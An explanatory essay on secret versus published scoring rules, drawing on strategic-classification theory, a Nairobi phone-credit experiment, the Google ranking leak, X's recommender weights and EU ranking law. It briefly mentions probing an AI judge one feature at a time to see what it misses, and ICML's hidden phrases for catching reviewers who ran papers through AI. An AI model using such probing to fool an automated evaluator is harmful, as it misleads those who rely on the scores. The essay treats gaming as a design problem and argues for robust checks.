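People's estimate of a secret rule may be nearly right, but gaming moves many of them into the small range where it is wrong, because they stop once they think they have enough points. Some of the results that secrecy changes may correct mistakes the scorer would have made with a published rule. But if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure, the scorer must make more mistakes by keeping the rule secret than by publishing it.

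Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the examiner had left the pass mark at 70 and published it, everyone from 55 up would have passed. If the examiner had hidden it and applicants had aimed for 69, the unqualified ones would have gamed their scores and still failed, so only the qualified would have passed. Secrecy can therefore make a rule more accurate if the rule makes no allowance for gaming, but less accurate if it does.

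People in this model trust their estimates completely, but a sensible applicant unsure of the pass mark would aim a few points higher. That would save many of the qualified applicants in the example, though it would take them some extra effort. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity could be large. Secrecy especially harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people's results to learn from.

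*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a scorer that keeps revising its rule. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the old ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the upper limit on the scorer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher when old rules influence people for longer. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that some rule would make no mistakes.

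### Paying people to game an algorithm in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested secrecy in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded how participants used their phones, including their calls, texts and battery levels. It imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders that base credit decisions on such data. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

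The experiment had three stages:

1. For the first few weeks, participants used their phones as usual, which showed how phone use varied with income and other characteristics.
2. The researchers then paid for single behaviours, for example 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call, to learn how easily people could change them.
3. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that a participant was, say, a high earner. Some participants learned only the target and the reward, while others also got the formula and a calculator.

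An online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, dated August 2026, gives an example of a disclosed formula. It paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every ten calls made, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts sent or received.

The team compared a standard formula, which used whatever had best predicted the target in the first stage, with a "strategy-robust" one, which also allowed for how easily people could fake each behaviour. The number of texts people sent, for instance, responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the working day. For the income target, the standard formula deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent, and the robust one only 0.1.

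The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all targets:

| Formula | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 9.3%. The robust formula thus avoided more than half of the error that disclosure added, but the secret standard formula was still more accurate.

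People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. The researchers estimated how each group changed the behaviours that the formulas rewarded or penalised. When the formula was disclosed, 75% of these estimates were in the profitable direction, compared with 39% when it was secret. Many of the estimates were too noisy to rely on individually, but the difference fits the idea that people need to know a formula to game it.

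The experiment measured how much secrecy helps when the formula stays secret. To stop participants from learning between weeks, the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge for a target if that person had already seen its formula. A real lender's customers can share what they learn for years, and a few will go as far as buying 30 SIM cards. The predictions were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The percentages might be quite different for a score that predicts well.

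### Google's secrets in court and on GitHub

Parts of Google's ranking system have become public twice in recent years. In October 2023, the Google executive Pandu Nayak testified at the US government's antitrust trial about Navboost, which adjusts rankings using 13 months of clicks on search results.

Internal Google documentation was on the code-sharing site GitHub from 27 March to 7 May 2024, according to DesignRush. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the marketing company SparkToro, received an email about it on 5 May and later publicized the leak. The documents listed 14,014 attributes that Google's systems could store about pages, sites and searches. They didn't include the weights, so ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but said that some might be outdated or incomplete.

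Rappler reports that the documents suggested Google collected, and might use, data that its representatives had said it did not use in ranking, such as clicks and activity in its Chrome browser. Outsiders had suspected this for years. In 2014 Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on one of his pages, which rose from seventh place to first within hours. This was a single test without a control, but its result was consistent with what the documents suggested about clicks a decade later.

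The leak probably helped people gaming the rankings less than its size suggests. It listed 14,014 attributes but not their weights, so they still have to find out by experiment which ones matter, and people were already selling fake clicks before the leak. It also helped honest site owners, who learned not to take Google's public statements about ranking at face value. No public figures show whether manipulation increased afterwards, so we can't tell from this case how much harm a fuller disclosure would do.

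A later dispute concerned scores rather than the formula. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including a spam score for each page. When Google appealed in January 2026, it argued that spammers could exploit this information if it leaked. The worry is reasonable, because a spammer who could look up the scores could change a page one feature at a time and see what the filter misses, much as the BITE program did with AI judges.

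### X's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses posts for people's feeds. A model predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and the software adds up the results:

score = the sum of weight × predicted probability over all reactions

Twitter also published the weights. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the author then engaged with for 75, and a report for −369. Raising the chance of such an exchange with the author by one percentage point therefore added 0.75 to a post's score, more than a guaranteed like. Authors could see that answering comments would raise their scores. Whether doing so is gaming depends on whether Twitter wanted more conversation or better posts.

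Readers of the code quickly found labels that marked posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter removed the labels and said it had used them only to monitor the system. Others noticed that blocks, mutes and reports lowered an account's reputation, so a group could suppress someone by coordinating them. A public software vulnerability database lists this as a flaw that people exploited in March and April 2023. Because the code came out on the last day of March, some of those people may have exploited the flaw without it.

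Twitter withheld the trained model and its data, so nobody could use the code to check what a particular user would see. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that meaningful transparency must cover the training data as well as the variables and weights. Twitter's release was arguably more useful to someone who wants a post to spread, who can use the weights, than to an auditor, who would learn more from the missing model and data. When X released a new version in January 2026, it published the same kind of formula without the values of the weights.

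### What European law requires

A 2019 EU regulation is meant to inform honest businesses about how rankings work without helping others manipulate them. Online marketplaces, app stores and search engines must describe the main factors that determine ranking and explain why some matter more than others. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, or anything that would with reasonable certainty let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws covered most of the same issues.

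One of those laws, the Digital Services Act, imposes a similar duty on platforms that recommend content. It also requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year and to explain their recommender systems to regulators who ask. In January 2025 the Commission demanded X's internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it.

Auditors can look for errors or favouritism without revealing to spammers how the system works. But a confidential audit doesn't help a shop owner who wants to know why sales have collapsed, and each additional person who knows the rule could leak it.

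### Random and changing rules

A scorer can publish its rule and still leave part of the outcome to chance. Suppose the examiner announces that a computer will pick the pass mark at random between 60 and 80 after the exam. Each extra point in that range then raises an applicant's chance of passing by five percentage points. If a pass is worth 30, each extra point is worth 1.5. Gaming costs 2 a point, so nobody games. If applicants' levels are evenly spread, the examiner misjudges 5% of them, compared with 15% when everyone knows the mark is 70.

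The drawback is that two equally good applicants can get different results. Random marks also discourage study, which costs 10 a point. Björkegren and colleagues note that uncertainty reduces manipulation further if people dislike risk. But they also note that deliberately obscuring the rule defeats a main purpose of transparency, letting people know how they are being judged.

Frequent changes to a scoring rule make knowledge of the old rule less useful. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting the standard formula after each round of gaming brought its performance close to that of the robust formula after about four rounds. Its performance then declined, and it ended up predicting intelligence less accurately than if it had never been refitted. Frequent changes also burden honest people, who have to keep finding out what the scorer wants.

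A scorer can also favour features that stay hard to fake even when everyone knows about them. Kenyan participants found it harder to change how much their texting varied from day to day than how many texts they sent. But one of the most informative features, a phone's average battery level, was easy to alter. Dropping every easily altered feature discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse, so the robust formula kept some of them with smaller weights.

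### Designs that survive disclosure

Security engineers generally don't rely on a secret design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. The method behind a modern cipher is usually public, and only the key is secret. The key is a random number, so its owner can replace it if it leaks.

The weights in a score are harder to protect than a cryptographic key. Every result the scorer releases reveals a little about them, and the scorer can't replace them with random numbers, as it could with a key, because they have to reflect quality.

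Some checks still work when they are public. The ads.txt lists of authorised ad sellers are public by design, and a program that checks maths answers is just as hard to fool when its code is public, provided the answers stay hidden. No comparable test can show that a web page is useful or a hotel is pleasant, so scorers rely on signs such as links and stars, which are easier to fake once people know scorers use them.

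A scorer can sometimes publish the method and keep something random secret, as exam boards do with their questions. ICML used random phrases this way to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use, but the phrases were in the PDF, where anyone who had read about the trap could find them.
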